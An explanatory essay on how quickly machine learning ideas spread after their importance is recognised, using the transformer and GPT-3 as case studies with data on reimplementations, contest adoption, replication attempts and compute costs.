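# How fast machine learning ideas spread once their importance is recognized

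## What counts as an idea spreading, and when timing starts

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples or trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Much of its progress comes from ideas, such as new model designs, better training methods and cheaper ways to run models. A few of these ideas have sharply improved what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, and other groups have eventually adopted them. How soon this happens matters to companies that hope to keep a lead, and to governments that may notice a dangerous idea only after everyone else has. Reported intervals range from a few days to about two years, and much of that variation comes from people timing different events.

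### Ideas, weights, data and compute

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers inside it, often many billions. Training sets those numbers. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a very large set of examples, called the training data. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

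Compute is the arithmetic used to train and run a model. The word can refer to the total number of operations, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations), or to hardware capacity, the number of operations a group's chips can perform per second. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the two. A small cluster of chips can in principle reach a large total by running for longer, so a shortage of hardware often causes delay.

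*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. Some apply before and during training, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) or a better method of cleaning data. Others apply once a base model exists, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model toward answers that people prefer. The rest make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision.

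The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and compute. It also excludes general knowledge that is already public, such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. Excluding public knowledge makes sense for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who wrote for companies with secrets to protect. Anyone timing the spread of an idea has to relax that exclusion, because much of the spreading happens after publication.

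A company can lock a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but an idea sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that even something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. A thief who gets the weights has a working model the same day, while someone who overhears an idea still needs chips, data and engineers to turn it into a model. A group that has all of these can reuse the idea in every model it builds afterwards. Knowing an idea, getting it to work at small scale and matching the system that made it famous are therefore separate achievements, and a group can stop at any of them.

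### Five dates

Five events in the life of an idea can each carry a date.

1. **First publication or demonstration.** The originating group describes the method, or shows a result without explaining it. Outsiders get a recipe in one case and only proof of possibility in the other.
2. **Recognition.** People outside the originating group start to act as if the idea matters.
3. **First outside reimplementation.** Another group has a working version, at any scale. A toy model on one graphics card counts.
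4. **Adoption by most of a field.** This needs a choice of field and of measure, since a method can dominate new research papers long before it dominates commercial products, or the reverse.
5. **A matching system at full scale.** Another group's system performs about as well as the original.

Judging whether a copy performs "about as well" as the original requires a tolerance. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a Rethink Priorities study of nine such models, Ben Cottier counted a model as a replication only if it had an identical architecture, started training from random weights and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests. He called the 2% somewhat arbitrary. The choice of event matters more than the tolerance. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Cottier put the gap at seven months if timing ends when another company produces a better model,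 and at 23 months if it ends with a successful deliberate copy.

A hypothetical example shows how the same idea can correctly be said to spread in either days or years. Suppose a university group publishes a rule that halves the compute needed for training by skipping examples the model already predicts well, but few people notice. Six months later, a company releases a large model trained with the rule that is far better than expected for its budget, and rival laboratories reassign staff that week.

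| Event | Date | Since publication | Since recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper appears | 1 March, year 1 | – | – |
| Rival laboratories reassign staff | 1 September, year 1 | 6 months | – |
| A student posts a working small version | 5 September, year 1 | 6 months | 4 days |
| Most new papers in the field use the rule | 1 June, year 2 | 15 months | 9 months |
| A second company matches the large model | 1 September, year 3 | 30 months | 24 months |

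A journalist could correctly report that a student copied the breakthrough in four days, and the first company could correctly tell its investors that it held a two-year lead. Neither figure would help much in predicting the other. The second company knew the rule throughout those two years and probably had it running on small models within the first month. It spent the rest of the time raising money, getting chips and learning to train models at a size it had never tried.

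These events can happen in a different order. If the student had tried the rule in April out of curiosity, the first reimplementation would have come five months before recognition. A rich rival can also match the original before most of the field has changed its standard practice.

### Why the recognition date is hard to fix

An idea's publication usually has a clear date. Its recognition is harder to date because it is a change in what many people believe, and it becomes visible only when they write code, reassign researchers or buy hardware. Companies often make those decisions in private, so the public signs tend to come late.

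Recognition can come long after publication. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), published in February by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a training method named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. The average replaces a second network that older methods needed to estimate how good an answer should be, which saves a good deal of computing. GRPO raised the scores of a model with 7 billion weights by between 4 and 6.5 percentage points on each of four mathematics tests, a useful but not sensational gain. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's later popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, which the company released in January 2025. Measuring GRPO's spread from the first paper instead of from R1's release adds about eleven months to every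 interval.

Researchers also recognize an idea's importance one task at a time. The transformer drew attention at once. In the NIPS reviews of *Attention is All you Need* (2017), the paper that introduced it, one reviewer described the work as already "the talk of the community" and had spent a long time reimplementing it. The reviewers were impressed by better and faster machine translation, and by results on related tasks that turn one sequence of words into another. In Google's announcement that August, *Transformer*, Uszkoreit (2017) made a wider claim, but still about language. Three years later the design was standard for text, while image recognition still mostly used convolutional networks, an older design that scans a picture through small windows.

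In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut pictures into patches and fed them to a nearly unmodified transformer. When trained on 1.3 million images, the model was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on about 300 million, the largest version beat a leading convolutional model on the standard ImageNet test, 88.55% to 87.54%, using about a quarter of the processor time. So 2017 is a fair recognition date for the transformer as a translation method, but too early for its recognition as a general-purpose design.

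Another difficulty, suggested by the image result, is that some ideas look unimportant until somebody tries them at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, the older networks that read text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loose target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending the fitted curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. A group that ran only the small comparison would have seen that the transformer was a good idea, but could have missed how much its advantage would grow with scale.

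Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, use "compute-dependent" for ideas that bring large benefits only at large scale. In their tests, these ideas made smaller models worse, while larger models did about as well with them as without them. They did not test models large enough to expect a large benefit, so their results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. If the effect is real, a laboratory with little compute can test an idea carefully and wrongly conclude that it does not matter. Its importance then goes unrecognized until someone with more compute tests it. Cottier drew a similar conclusion about Google and DeepMind, GPT-3's best-equipped rivals. In his view, they already had the engineers, data and computing power, and lacked only the knowledge of how useful such a model would be.

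Hindsight distorts all of this, because historians of a technology start with the ideas that succeeded and look back for the moment when people noticed them. Many other ideas caused a month of excitement, were reimplemented and then faded, and nobody assigns them a recognition date. Studying only the successful ideas makes recognition look more reliable than it was, because an official or a rival at the time would have had to tell those ideas apart from the rest. A second gap in the record matters more for the question of secrecy. If a company has used an important technique for three years and told no one, outsiders cannot count it among the ideas that spread slowly. Measured diffusion times are therefore probably too short as an estimate for all important ideas, though nobody can say by how much.

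The date of recognition is also partly a matter of choice. Using the earliest sign of outside interest, rather than the height of the excitement, makes every interval after recognition longer. It is sensible to give a range of dates and to state which task the recognition concerned and what behaviour marks it.

### Four ways for an idea to arrive

Cottier described four mechanisms by which one group acquires a model, a dataset, code or an idea that another group already has.

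- *Open publication*: the originators make the thing public, or allow someone else to.
- *Replication*: another group trains its own copy of an existing model, to the standard described above.
- *Incremental research*: another group makes a relatively small change to an existing method and ends up with something comparable or better.
- *Multiple discovery*: two groups reach the same idea or result independently.

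The line between replication and incremental research is not always clear. A company that reads a rival's paper, changes a few details and trains a stronger model has done incremental research, even if its only goal was to catch up. Counting only declared replications therefore makes diffusion look slower than it was. Cottier left theft and leaks by staff out of his study because they did not seem to have played a part by 2022.

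Multiple discovery differs from the other mechanisms in that nothing passes between the groups. It still has to enter any estimate of what a control achieves, because a control can only block transmission. Suppose publication would give a rival an idea today, and the rival would otherwise have found it alone in six months. Perfect secrecy then buys six months. If the secret leaks after two, secrecy buys two. In general:

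delay gained = (the earlier of independent discovery and leak) − (the date the rival would have had the idea anyway)

The history of science suggests that independent discovery is common. The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in 1961 that discoveries made only once are the "residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). More recent evidence offers some support. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) tested a method for detecting simultaneous discoveries from citation patterns. Of 80 labelled papers, 64 turned out to be simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread one finding over several publications. The other 34 had a truly independent counterpart, but because the test was designed to find such pairs, 34 in 80 is not an estimate of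 the rate across science.

For AI, estimates of the delay are mostly guesswork. Cottier thought that without OpenAI's publications, another group would have reached GPT-3's capabilities, or the scaling laws behind it, in about six months, with a 90% interval of one to eighteen months. The width of that interval reflects how little anyone can know about a history that did not happen. The delay surely also varies a great deal between ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an insight's shelf life depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon someone else finds it, and they expect it to range from weeks to years.

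### What a late control could still move

If a company or government acts only after recognition, by imposing secrecy, restricting further research or limiting access to chips, which of the five dates can it still change?

Once an idea has been published and its importance recognized, the first outside reimplementation may be days away, or may already have happened, if the method is public. If outsiders have seen only a demonstration, keeping the method secret still offers some protection, but less than before. Rivals now know that a solution exists and will put people to work on finding it, so independent discovery should come sooner.

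Adoption and full-scale matching come later and depend on more than knowledge, so a measure introduced late has more chance to affect them. Limits on compute affect the matching date most directly. They may also slow the search for new ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* points out that researchers need compute to develop and test a method, sometimes a large number of operations in total and sometimes just many chips at once. Sanderson and colleagues expect hardware controls to hinder compute-dependent ideas and to do much less against those that help at every scale.

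Delaying the matching date is more useful if only the full-scale system is dangerous, because two years is a long time to prepare. If the student's small version can already do harm, the control was too late on 5 September.

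## A published paper with working code: the transformer

Google published nearly everything about the transformer within a week: the design, the training recipe, the test scores and the code. The training data was already public. The transformer's history therefore roughly shows how fast an important idea can spread when almost nothing about it is secret.

### How it works

Before 2017 the best translation programs were mostly recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. A recurrent network reads a sentence in order and updates a running summary after each word, so it cannot start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. This makes poor use of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip most groups train on, which is fast only when it can do many calculations at once. Information about the first word also has to pass through nine updates to reach the tenth.

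The transformer drops the running summary. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words in the sentence, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. The network processes a whole sentence in a few large matrix multiplications, comparing every pair of words directly. In an example from the NIPS paper that introduced the design, parts of a trained network connect the verb "making" with "more difficult" later in the sentence. The comparison ignores word order, so the network also adds a numerical code for each word's position.

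### Why translators noticed at once

Researchers usually score translation programs with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a program's word sequences match a human translation. By 2017 many groups were reporting BLEU on the same English–German task, with about 4.5 million public sentence pairs for training and a fixed test. Kaiser (2017) compared the transformer with competing models on that test in Google's 19 June post, *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library*. GPU-days below are training time multiplied by the number of GPUs, with no correction for differences between chips.

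| System | Type | Training time | GPU-days | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | attention only | 3 days on 8 GPUs | 24 | 28.4 |
| SliceNet | convolutional | 6 days on 32 GPUs | 192 | 26.1 |
| ConvS2S | convolutional | 18 days on 1 GPU | 18 | 25.1 |
| GNMT | recurrent | 1 day on 96 GPUs | 96 | 24.6 |
| Moses | phrase tables, no neural network | – | – | 20.6 |

GNMT, Google's recurrent system, had beaten the older phrase-based method by 4 points. The transformer beat GNMT by another 3.8, so a single paper brought almost as large a gain as the move to neural networks had.

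The smaller of the two models in the NIPS paper was arguably more persuasive. It scored 27.3 after 12 hours on eight GPUs. The best earlier result, 26.36, came from a combination of several convolutional networks that had taken about 23 times as much compute to train. Sceptics could also check Google's claim themselves with little hardware, without waiting for a special test. According to Kaiser, a small transformer reached 24.9, slightly above GNMT, after one day on a single GPU.

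### Quick copies and reliable copies

Kaiser's post also announced Tensor2Tensor, the software library that Google's researchers had used to train the transformer. Anyone could now download the original program and run it. Running someone else's program takes very little understanding of it, so it is weaker evidence that an idea is spreading than writing a new version from the paper.

At least one outsider seems to have started reimplementing the transformer before the official code came out. A programmer recalls opening an unofficial project when no official code existed, in notes copied by the index site Ecosyste.ms (*A TensorFlow Implementation of the Transformer*, 2017). If that is right, the first outside reimplementation began within about a week of the paper.

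The code did not work properly, however. The programmer later fixed faults in the position codes and in the masking, which hides the words the network is supposed to predict. If the masking is wrong, a network can use the answers during training, appear to perform very well, and then fail when it has to translate without them. Strangers who tried the code and reported problems deserve much of the credit for finding the bugs.

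The transformer soon had a reputation for being hard to implement correctly. *The Annotated Transformer*, published in April 2018 by the Harvard researcher Rush, repeated this view but called the original paper very clearly written. Rush rebuilt the model in 400 lines of code, with the paper's text alongside, and ran it on four GPUs. Rush marked only a few details as very important, including the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The rate has to climb steadily at first (for 4,000 steps in the original) and then decline. The paper gave the formula, but a reader could easily have taken it for a minor setting.

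Rush's code drew on OpenNMT, an open translation toolkit developed by Harvard and the company Systran. OpenNMT's Python edition reached 26.9 on the English–German test, 1.5% below Google's 27.3 for the same size of model. That would fall within the 2% tolerance that Cottier later used for language models. So by April 2018 at the latest, an outside group had replicated the smaller model, in the ordinary sense of the word.

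Amazon had its own version by then. *SOCKEYE* (Hieber, Domhan and colleagues, 2017), published in December 2017 and revised in June 2018, describes a toolkit that Amazon released for building translation systems. Hieber and colleagues trained transformers with three toolkits on data from a 2017 translation contest. For English–German, Amazon's Sockeye scored 27.5, the European toolkit Marian 27.4 and Google's Tensor2Tensor 26.3. Training took between 52 and 70 hours on two or four GPUs. The best recurrent network in their comparison scored 25.9, so people with no stake in Google's paper also found that the transformer did better. The ranking of the three toolkits is less reliable, because Hieber and colleagues had no time to tune each one fully.

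They also had trouble with Google's own program. Translation software usually splits rare words into fragments before training. When the Amazon team supplied already-split text, following an existing recipe in Tensor2Tensor, the translations came out too short and scored far below the published results. The team never found the cause, and got good results only after letting Google's program do its own splitting as well. Official code clearly saved other groups a lot of guesswork, but even well-equipped engineers could lose time to a failure that the paper didn't help them fix.

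### Counting converts

The yearly contest at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, is a fairly direct measure of whether translation researchers have changed their methods, which a few working copies do not show. Teams receive the same training data and then translate a new set of news stories, and human judges score the results.

The transformer was published too late for outside teams to use it in the 2017 WMT translation contest. WMT's *Shared Task* (2017) set a deadline of 8 May for most languages and 22 May for Chinese, and the transformer paper appeared on 12 June. The usual choice then was a recurrent network with attention, which let the program use the relevant part of the source sentence as it produced each word. *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes one such entry, built with OpenNMT. *The University of Edinburgh's Neural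 MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) describes several others, which tied for first place in 11 of 12 translation directions among teams that used only the supplied data.

The next deadline, in WMT's *translation task* (2018), was 21 May 2018, just over eleven months after the paper. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, classified the entries:

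| Design | Systems in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 29 |
| Older recurrent design with attention | 4 |
| Phrase-based statistics | 3 |
| Hand-written rules | 2 |

That is about three quarters of the 38 systems they classified. The share is approximate because some entries combined several designs and one system could compete in several languages. The contest also included translations from five online services whose designs the organisers did not know.

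The teams that had switched to the transformer included Microsoft, Facebook, Alibaba, Tencent, the Japanese telecoms company NTT, and university groups in Finland, Germany, Spain and the United States. Several had made substantial improvements of their own. A team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology found a way to save memory that let a model four times larger fit on one GPU, which improved its score by 1.2 BLEU. The Chinese NiuTrans team started from a standard transformer and gained between 2.3 and 3.8 points by changing the model and the way it combined and reranked translations. The company behind ModernMT entered the commercial system it was offering customers in July 2018.

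Edinburgh, which had done so well the year before, was slower to switch, using transformers for half the models in its Estonian and Finnish systems and keeping recurrent networks for its other languages. LMU Munich entered the same basic design as in 2017, built with the same toolkit. Perhaps a group with a finely tuned older system gains less from switching early, although Bojar and colleagues give no reasons for either group's choice.

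Because the contest is held once a year, its results don't show when during those eleven months the teams switched. The entrants are also specialists who badly want a higher score, so ordinary users of translation software probably switched later. Recurrent networks certainly stayed in use. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a set of tests for comparing training hardware, still included GNMT alongside the transformer in October 2019. The designers knew GNMT was less accurate but kept it to represent the many applications that ran on recurrent networks.

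### The second recognition

The transformer showed early signs that it could do more than translate. In the June 2017 post, Kaiser reported that Google's team had tried it on parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Researchers had spent decades building specialised parsers, but within a week the transformer scored 91.3 on the standard measure, against 91.7 for the best comparable system. The NIPS paper ended with plans to apply it to images, audio and video. By April 2018 Rush was describing it as a new design for many language tasks besides translation.

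Two systems released in 2018 forced other groups to act on this impression. In June OpenAI presented GPT, which used only the half of the transformer that writes output and learned to predict the next word in thousands of books. With small adjustments, the same network could then answer questions or judge whether one sentence followed from another, and it set new records on 9 of the 12 tasks that OpenAI tried. Google's BERT followed in October. It used the other half, which reads input, and learned by filling in words that the researchers had hidden. It set records on 11 tasks.

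Google released BERT's code and weights within weeks of the paper, so other groups could skip the first and longest stage of training and adapt the downloaded network to their own task in hours. In mid-2019 Facebook published RoBERTa, a retrained version with better results, and that October Google said it was using BERT in its search engine.

This use of the transformer also depended on a separate idea, training a network on large amounts of ordinary text before teaching it a task. Earlier in 2018, other researchers had made that idea work with LSTMs, and that year people recognized the value of combining it with the transformer. It would be a little unfair to call the rest of the field slow for missing this in 2017, when the training technique was still taking shape. Publication dates also lag behind what people knew. OpenAI must have chosen the transformer some months before June 2018,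 since training GPT alone took about a month.

### Which clock to use

| Event | Date | Time since the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Outside version begun, by its programmer's account | before 19 June 2017 | under a week |
| Google announces its code | 19 June 2017 | 1 week |
| Amazon describes Sockeye | December 2017 | 6 months |
| OpenNMT copy within 2% of the smaller model | by April 2018 | 10 months or less |
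| Transformers in three quarters of contest systems | 21 May 2018 | 11 months |
| GPT | June 2018 | 12 months |
| BERT | October 2018 | 16 months |

The NIPS reviewers were already impressed that same summer, so for translation, publication and recognition were only weeks apart. Measured from either date, code spread within days and most of the leading specialists had switched to the transformer in less than a year.

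The choice of starting date makes a large difference for general language modelling. BERT came 16 months after the transformer paper but only four months after GPT, the first strong public evidence for combining the transformer with pretraining. A group that only wanted to use BERT waited a few weeks. For most of the 16 months, the transformer design was public and working while researchers learned what else it could do.

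By October 2018, at least five public toolkits included the transformer, and teams across Europe, Asia and North America had trained their own versions, so it was too late to keep the design from anyone who wanted it.

### What made it quick

Google published much more than the central idea. The NIPS paper gave the number and size of the layers, the learning-rate formula, the hardware and the training time. It also had a table of results from changing one part of the model at a time, so an imitator could tell which details needed care. For instance, using one attention calculation per layer instead of eight in parallel lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU, while using a different kind of position code made almost no difference.

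Imitators could then use the public test to check whether they had succeeded. A faulty transformer still produces translations, so without a score to aim for, its builder might easily have concluded that the idea was overrated. The Amazon team knew that something was wrong with its first attempt at Google's program because the published results were so much better.

Shared toolkits brought each successful copy of the transformer to more people. *OpenNMT* (2018) argues that as methods become standard, researchers need open versions to compare against and extend. Hieber and colleagues complained that translation researchers had many toolkits and no dominant one, which made it hard to compare improvements. But several toolkits were enough for adoption, because once the maintainers of one had added the transformer, its users could switch without writing a new program. Systran used OpenNMT for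 a recurrent network in 2017, and a year later Aalto University in Finland and the company Ubiqus used it for transformers.

These advantages all arrived together, so we can't tell from one case how much each contributed. My guess is that needing little compute to train mattered most, because it made every other problem easier to fix.

A team that found a bug could fix it and have a new result the next day. *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* (2018) describes a transformer trained on a single GTX 1080, a graphics card sold for video games. It scored 26.37 on the English–German test, about a point below Google's. The RWTH Aachen team trained the large models for its 2018 contest entry on four GPUs in roughly eight days. Training GPT took a month on eight GPUs, about ten times the GPU time of Google's best translation model, and later language models needed far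 more.

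## A published result that is expensive to repeat: GPT-3

OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020 in a long paper that explained how the company had built it. Checking the result took millions of dollars' worth of computing, whereas a sceptic could check the transformer's main result on a single GPU. GPT-3's history is therefore a good test of what happens when outsiders know roughly how to repeat a result but most of them can't afford to.

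### A known design, ten times larger

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues kept the basic design of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before, which was a transformer that learns to predict the next piece of a text. They describe the change as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the amount and variety of text, and the length of training. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, compared with about 100 million in the first GPT, 1.5 billion in GPT-2, and 17 billion in the largest comparable model before GPT-3, which came from Microsoft.

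The extra size made it practical to give the model a new task by typing a few examples into the input, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. This left the model's weights unchanged. With earlier models, engineers usually used fine-tuning, which means training the model further on thousands of examples of the task. OpenAI had tried putting examples in the input with GPT-2, but it answered only 4% of the questions correctly on one standard test.

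Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million weights up to 175 billion. On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with size, and larger models made better use of examples in the prompt. On a set of trivia questions, the full model scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. With several examples, it matched or beat the best fine-tuned models that also answered without looking anything up. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

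The smooth improvement mattered to rivals because it suggested they could estimate in advance what a bigger budget would buy. In January 2020 some of the same researchers had published scaling laws, curves that relate a language model's prediction error to its size and to the amount of text and compute used to train it. GPT-3 showed that the curves still held at a much larger scale and that lower prediction error brought useful abilities. So the important idea was that it was worth spending far more money on an existing method.

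Most of the public took about seven weeks to notice GPT-3. Google searches for it stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July 2020, then rose sharply as early users of OpenAI's online service posted examples of it writing working code. Specialists at rival laboratories probably understood the paper sooner, so a recognition date anywhere between late May and late July is defensible.

### Seven months or 23

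In the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier counted a later model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text piece by piece, used at least 10²³ FLOP in training, and was dense, meaning that all its weights take part in every prediction. GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute is an imperfect measure of ability, since a developer can waste it, but it allows some comparison between models trained mainly on English, Korean or Chinese, which no single test could rank fairly.

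Cottier filtered a database of AI systems for large language models and asked specialists what he had missed. He then chose nine models to study closely, including GPT-3, and favoured those that resembled GPT-3, imitated it or seemed to be influenced by it. Two of the nine did not meet his definition, but he kept them because they looked like failed attempts. He also surveyed other large models more quickly. The table gives his estimates of when developers finished training each model, except for HyperClova and GLM-130B, where it gives the announcement dates instead.

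| Model | Developer | Date | Months after GPT-3 paper | Cottier's judgement against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | 7 | better |
| HyperClova | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 12 | plausibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | June 2021 | about 12 | similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | July 2021 | 14 | better |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | September 2021 | 16 | probably as good |
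| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | 18 | better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | 20 | worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | 20 | similar, a view he later revised |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and partners, China | August 2022 | 26 | probably better |

The seven-month interval runs from the day OpenAI published GPT-3 to the month DeepMind finished training Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights that set new records on 81% of the tasks DeepMind tried. Both companies held back their papers, so the gap is longer when measured between the same stages. Cottier thinks OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 by about October 2019, which would put DeepMind about 14 months behind in training. It was about 18 months behind in publication, because it announced Gopher only in December 2021.

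The 23-month interval ends in May 2022, when Meta published OPT-175B, although Meta had finished the training in January. Cottier knew of only one other group that had clearly set out to copy GPT-3. Most capable companies had little reason to copy it exactly when they could get more attention by building a larger model or one in their own language. Their models came from incremental research, and Cottier counted nine of them before OPT. So 23 months is a poor measure of how long rivals took to become able to copy GPT-3, since several could probably have done it by the middle of 2021.

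### How close the copy came

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's attempt to repeat GPT-3. The team took the number and size of the layers and most of the training settings from OpenAI's paper, which spared them a lot of searching for good values. They collected their own text, mostly from public datasets, and trained on 992 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs.

Even with the recipe, the training run was often interrupted. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. The team estimated that another 70 or more restarts happened automatically. The prediction error also shot up several times, and the engineers had to go back to a saved copy of the model, lower the learning rate and try again. Partway through, they tried a different training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back.

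Zhang and colleagues reported that OPT, given only an instruction, roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tasks and did worse on three. When the input included examples, OPT did worse than GPT-3 by an amount that varied widely between tasks. Cottier calculated that OPT's accuracy was about 2% lower on average over 14 tests, which only just met his standard for a replication.

After Cottier published the study, readers who had used both models told him that OPT was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, regardless of the test results. In January 2023 he added a note agreeing that OPT was very probably significantly less capable, and he told one reader that he would probably not have called it a successful replication if he had started the project then. He also said that BLOOM, another large model released in 2022, was very probably significantly less capable than GPT-3. By that stricter standard,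 the study contains no successful copy of GPT-3. The next candidate for an equally good model that outside researchers could obtain was GLM-130B, which came 26 months after GPT-3 and was not meant as a copy.

### What each model cost

Cottier estimated the resources used to build the original and the copy. He thought each range had a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
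|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, with experiments and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

By the central estimates, the final run became seven times cheaper in two years, though given the ranges, the ratio could be anywhere from about two to 22. The totals are even less certain, because Cottier had no accounts from either company. He assumed that a project's total compute spending is around three times the cost of its final run, a number he based on intuition and one specialist's opinion.

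Better chips explain most of the fall. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which can perform at most 125 trillion operations per second at the precision used for training. The A100 can perform 312 trillion, and by 2022 Google's cloud service rented out the two chips at similar prices. The A100 that Meta used also has more than twice the memory, so engineers can split a huge model among fewer chips. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI got 21% of its chips' top speed and Meta 47%, or about 26 trillion and 147 trillion operations per second per chip. That is nearly a sixfold difference, though the companies may measure this in different ways.

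A new idea then made the same level of performance cheaper still. In March 2022 DeepMind published a revised scaling law, which estimates a model's prediction error from its number of weights, N, and the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it trains on, D:

prediction error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the second term, for model size, is about 0.06 and the third, for amount of text, is about 0.25. Most of the error that OpenAI could have removed therefore came from training on too little text. A model with only 15 billion weights and about 1.2 trillion tokens has terms of 0.14 and 0.17, which add up to the same error. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the smaller model needs about a third of the compute. Equal prediction error doesn't guarantee equal performance on every task. Meta had already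 finished training OPT when DeepMind published the law, but later groups could use the law to plan their models.

### Money first, then people who had done it before

Cottier thought compute was the largest obstacle for most groups. He estimated that an average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost around $660,000, far less than the compute. He was 85% confident that in GPT-3's first two years every publicly known model of its kind came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from such a company working with universities or a government. As an example of the latter, French research agencies gave about €3 million worth of supercomputer time to the large collaboration, organised by the company Hugging Face, that built BLOOM.

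Salaries understate the difficulty of finding the right people, though. Few engineers in 2020 had trained a model across hundreds of chips, and someone who designs good networks may have no idea why a run has failed in its third week. Cottier put the minimum at two years of combined experience with models of a billion weights or more. He also tried to show how skill and money substitute for each other:

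compute budget = K × Q × p × D / U

Here Q is the number of operations in the final run, and p is the rental price per operation on chips running at full speed. U is the fraction of full speed the team achieves, and D is the fraction of the normal rental price it pays (a different D from the one above). K is total compute divided by the compute in the final run, so it grows with every failed attempt.

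For GPT-3 on A100 chips, Q × p comes to about $0.8 million. A top laboratory that owns its hardware might reach U = 0.5, D = 0.3 and K = 2, and pay about $1 million in total. A less experienced team on rented chips might manage U = 0.3, D = 0.63 and K = 5, and pay nearly $9 million. After allowing for his uncertainty, Cottier concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with about $2 million. Four people with two years of combined experience might have done it with $10 million.

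EleutherAI, an independent research collective, is the hardest case to interpret. Its founders wanted to replicate GPT-3 but had no money for chips. They first borrowed processors through a Google program, but these were not enough. The cloud company CoreWeave then gave them GPUs in exchange for help testing its new hardware. They used these to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which was about a ninth of GPT-3's size and clearly weaker.

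Sid Black, who did the most work on that model, told Cottier that the team had run short of compute and could probably have replicated GPT-3 with more GPUs. Black later estimated a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary skill, which Cottier thought was too high. The team never got enough GPUs to try, so it is unknown whether it would have overcome failures like Meta's.

Cottier thinks Google and DeepMind held back because they doubted that a huge language model would be worth the cost. DeepMind had started enlarging its language models in late 2019, and Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told him that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push within the organisation. Google seems to have paid less attention to scaling and took 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said the company clearly had the resources earlier but may not have made such a model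 a priority.

For these two companies, the news that GPT-3 worked probably mattered more than the technical detail in the paper. The detail was more useful to groups further behind. Cottier estimated that using GPT-3's published settings saved EleutherAI about a month, while the lack of ready-made training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks.

### How smaller releases add up

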